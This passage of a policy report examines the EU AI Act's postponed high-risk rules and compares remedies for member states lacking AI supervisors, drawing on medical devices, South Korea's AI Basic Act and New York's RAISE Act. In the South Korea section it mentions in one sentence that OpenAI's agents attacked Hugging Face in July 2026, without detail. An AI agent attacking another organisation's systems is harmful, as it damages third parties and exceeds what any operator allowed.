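The main argument for postponement is that companies can't comply with rules when nobody can explain them or certify compliance. This argument is strongest for products that need a certificate from a notified body. If there are too few notified bodies, a strict start date keeps safe products off the market along with unsafe ones.

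The argument is weaker for hiring software, because most of its providers assess their own products. The Commission reminded governments that the standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. A company doesn't need a standard or a supervisor to test whether its software rejects more women than men, though it may have to redo some of the work later.

### What the delay costs

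People lose protection during the delay, even under some rules that the Omnibus did not postpone. Article 86 of the AI Act, which already applies, entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. But the Commission told governments that it would have no practical effect until the postponed rules begin, because no system legally counts as high-risk before then.

The delay also lets more products escape the rules for longer. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the exemption for high-risk systems already on sale covers a whole model once the provider has sold one unit. A company that sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called this combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev. The effect is probably smaller for software that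 changes often than for a machine that stays the same for a decade, but much depends on which updates are significant enough to end the exemption.

The Omnibus also benefits governments that are late in naming their authorities. It left the 2 August 2025 deadline in place, so they are still in breach, but their most demanding supervisory work now starts later. It also gave states an extra year, until August 2027, to set up a regulatory sandbox.

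In its proposal, the Commission estimated that the whole Omnibus would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature" and saw no real alternatives to compare.

Legislators could instead have postponed only the duties that depended on standards or certificates. The EU's data protection bodies apparently suggested something similar in a joint opinion in January 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* mentions a call to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. For example, an employer must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. The employer can do this by letter, without a technical standard, but legislators postponed this duty with the rest.

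### Medical devices: the deadlines kept moving

The EU had already postponed safety rules because there were too few organisations to check products. In 2017 it adopted two stricter regulations, on medical devices and laboratory tests. The notified bodies that had approved devices under the old rules had to qualify again under the new ones, and this took much longer than planned.

| Decision | Products | Old deadline | New deadline |
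|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Medical devices in general | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 |
| January 2022 | Laboratory tests that needed a notified body for the first time | 26 May 2022 | May 2025 to May 2027, depending on risk |
| March 2023 | Devices with certificates under the old rules | 26 May 2024 | December 2027 or December 2028, depending on risk |
| June 2024 | Laboratory tests already on the market | May 2025 to May 2027 | December 2027 to December 2029, depending on risk |

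The pandemic caused the 2020 postponement, and a lack of notified body capacity was a major reason for the later ones. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed about 8,100 applications under the new device rules, but notified bodies had issued only about 2,000 certificates. If the EU had kept to the 2024 deadline, hospitals could have lost devices they used every day.

This history suggests that one extension often leads to another, because a later date doesn't create more assessors. The EU could also have designed the AI delay better by making it conditional, like the 2023 extension. To get the extra time under that extension, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by 26 September 2024. The AI Omnibus gives every company the full delay, including those that have not begun to prepare.

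When the EU extended its deadlines for medical devices, patients also kept more protection than job applicants have now. The devices still had to meet the older EU safety rules, and many had certificates under them. Discrimination and data protection law applies to hiring software, but no earlier AI rules cover it while the new ones are postponed.

### South Korea: duties first, fines later

South Korea kept the start date of its AI Basic Act but postponed enforcement. The Act, a general AI law, includes duties to notify users and to label AI-generated content. The government rejected calls to suspend these duties and offered a grace period for fines, as Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions*.

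South Korea's AI act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its grace period suspends investigations as well as fines for at least a year, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, says it also suspends corrective orders. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, can still intervene if there is serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US government's International Trade Administration.

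The ministry's known work since January has been advice rather than enforcement. It has published guidelines and, with the Korean software industry's association, runs a help desk for companies. According to Chambers and Partners, it also planned to start a task force in February 2026 to review the act and its guidelines.

South Korea's government needed the time before the AI Basic Act took effect as much as companies did. The act called for several new bodies and procedures by then, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judges the 2025 preparations insufficient.

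Critics think the grace period makes the duties almost meaningless. IAPP quotes ministry documents that describe its effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium", which seems fair for most companies. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), so the loss of investigations and corrective orders probably matters more than the loss of fines.

The Korean approach still has two advantages over postponing the duty. Companies are legally bound, so a business customer can insist on compliance and a court can take a breach into account. The ministry also keeps its powers for the worst cases. The European Commission had no such powers over model providers before August 2026, however serious the incident. An exception like South Korea's might have let the Commission demand documents after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but only if a break-in that caused no deaths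 counted as serious enough.

A new authority could begin with warnings for companies that make honest mistakes and save fines for serious breaches, because the Omnibus expressly lists warnings and non-monetary measures among the penalties that EU member states may provide. A state could not announce that it would fine nobody for a year, however, since the AI Act requires penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Warnings would not help in Austria or Greece until those states have an authority to issue them.

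### New York: the office before the duties

New York is setting up its supervisor before companies' duties begin. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. The office must also create a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

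The office, known as DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November, more than seven weeks before the law takes effect. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that "large frontier developers" must register by 1 January. These companies train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. DIGIT will therefore have a list of the largest companies it supervises before it receives its first incident report. National authorities in the EU have no comparable list of chatbot makers.

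It is less certain that the office has enough staff. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire on 21 September, almost six months after the governor signed the law and just over three months before it takes effect. The portal has since been built and opened, perhaps with help from elsewhere in the department, but the office's current number of staff is unclear. The RAISE Act requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours, so the office needs people who can assess a technical report quickly from the first day.

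New York can also rely on its attorney general, a post that existed long before the RAISE Act. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Even if the new office is slow to hire, the state has lawyers who can take a company to court.

The EU also planned to have authorities in place before the duties applied, but most member states missed the deadline and the duties started anyway, so scheduling the authorities first does not guarantee that they will be ready. New York had an easier task because one state had to create one office for a small number of companies, while 27 EU governments had to create or choose authorities for thousands.

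Lawmakers could go further and let a duty begin only once the authority that enforces it exists. In the EU that would be a mistake, because any government could then keep the duty from applying in its own country by not appointing an authority.

### Appointing an existing body for the time being

A government that can't agree on a permanent supervisor can give the job to an existing regulator until it does. Poland did this under the Digital Services Act, and Ireland did it for its contact point under the AI Act. Article 70 of the AI Act does not prevent a state from replacing its authority later, so Austria could name its telecoms regulator now and keep negotiating the final arrangement.

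Appointing an existing authority as the interim regulator costs little and gives people somewhere to complain, but the authority may lack full powers, as Poland's did. It also has to fit the work around its existing tasks unless the government gives it more staff.

The Omnibus temporarily allows notified bodies that already certify products such as medical devices or lifts to assess the AI inside them without first obtaining a separate designation under the AI Act. The authority that approved them under the product law must have checked that they are independent and have enough AI expertise. A country can therefore have working assessors even if it has no notifying authority for AI.

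However, these notified bodies must apply for full designation within 18 months of the Omnibus's entry into force (by 27 January 2028), and a recital says their temporary power lasts only that long. If the recital is right, the power ends six months before the high-risk rules for products begin, although manufacturers who want their certificates early could still benefit. The article doesn't say that the power expires, so a body that applies on time can argue that it may keep using the power. The Commission should settle this well before 2028, or medical device makers may face another shortage of assessors.

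### Naming a default authority in the law

EU legislators can also name a default regulator in the law. The AI Act does this in finance and for high-risk AI in regulated products, where the existing supervisors act as regulators unless a member state decides otherwise.

The Omnibus added a default for notifying authorities. An authority that approves assessors under a product law also handles their applications under the AI Act, unless the state names another. The default covers only a combined application procedure, and only where the product law provides for one. The Commission told governments they must still designate notifying authorities for the AI Act.

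The Act sets no default regulator for ordinary chatbots or recruitment software, where the gap is widest. The legislators could have made the data protection or consumer protection authority responsible until a state chose another body. This would probably be lawful, since the Act already sets a default for banks. Governments would object to having the choice made for them, but they could replace the default at any time by choosing another body.

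A default authority also needs enforcement powers. Slovenia had a data protection authority throughout its GDPR gap, but it couldn't impose GDPR fines. To avoid this, the EU law would have to give the default authority the power to investigate and fine directly, and a procedure for doing so. The AI Office already has such powers, and legislators could extend that model to national authorities. However, some countries' courts and constitutions may require a local procedure as well.

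### Transferring the work to the Commission

The AI Act could also make the AI Office the supervisor in any country that has not appointed one. At present the Office's role depends on the type of AI system, not on whether a country has appointed a supervisor.

Other EU laws let a central body step in. The European Central Bank normally leaves smaller banks in the euro area to national supervisors, but it can take over supervision of any of them. It did so in 2019 for PNB Banka, at the Latvian supervisor's request. The financial markets regulator ESMA can restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall) in an emergency if national authorities have not done enough. The United Kingdom challenged that power, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2014.

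The short-selling law is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise rules for the single market. The Commission cites the same article as the legal basis for the Omnibus. A temporary transfer of AI supervision would therefore probably survive a legal challenge if the law set clear conditions for when it starts and ends.

The main obstacle to transferring supervision from late member states to the AI Office is staff. The Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts to supervise the systems it wanted to move to the AI Office under the Omnibus, compared with 117 across the member states. That would be less than half as many people, but the Commission was arguing for its own proposal. It planned to fill only 15 of the 53 posts by moving existing staff. Taking over from every late state would add an unpredictable workload,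 in many languages, to an office that is already short of people.

Having the Commission stand in for a missing national regulator would also give governments a reason to do nothing, since the Commission would do the work for free. The law could require a late state to pay for the Commission's work, which would at least remove the saving.

### Sharing experts

Sharing experts helps authorities that have powers but too little expertise. The AI Act lets member states call on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. Under the Omnibus, states may have to pay the experts, but only at the rate the Commission pays. The arrangement suits a small country that needs a language model specialist for three weeks and could not justify a permanent post.

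The Act also provides for EU testing facilities that can give market surveillance authorities technical advice. But outside experts can't receive complaints, order a company to change its product or impose a fine. The panel's members have limited time, so if 20 authorities asked for help with the same new model, most would have to wait. National authorities still need enough permanent staff to recognise a problem and ask the experts the right questions.

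### Which remedy fits which gap

A default authority with powers written directly into EU law would probably do the most for people in countries without a supervisor, and would leave them with more protection than another delay. The authority would still need money and staff from the government that had failed to appoint a supervisor. The table applies to AI systems under national supervision.

| Remedy | Unnamed | Unempowered | Unresourced | Where it stands |
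|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the duty | Only until the new date | Only until the new date | Gives the authority time to hire | Used in the AI Omnibus and for medical devices |
| Delay only the penalties | No | No | Frees staff for advice and serious cases | Used in South Korea |
| Set up the authority first | Yes, if the state meets its deadline | Yes, if the powers come in time | Only if hiring also starts early | Under way in New York; most EU states missed the deadline |
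| Appoint an existing body temporarily | Yes | Only if it has suitable powers or gets them | No, it adds to the body's work | Used in Poland under the Digital Services Act |
| Name a default authority in the law | Yes | Only if the law also grants powers and penalties | No | In the AI Act for banks and products, but not for most chatbots |
| Transfer the work to the Commission | Yes | Yes | Only if the AI Office gets more staff | Not in the AI Act; similar powers exist in banking and finance |
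| Share experts | No | No | Partly | In the AI Act |
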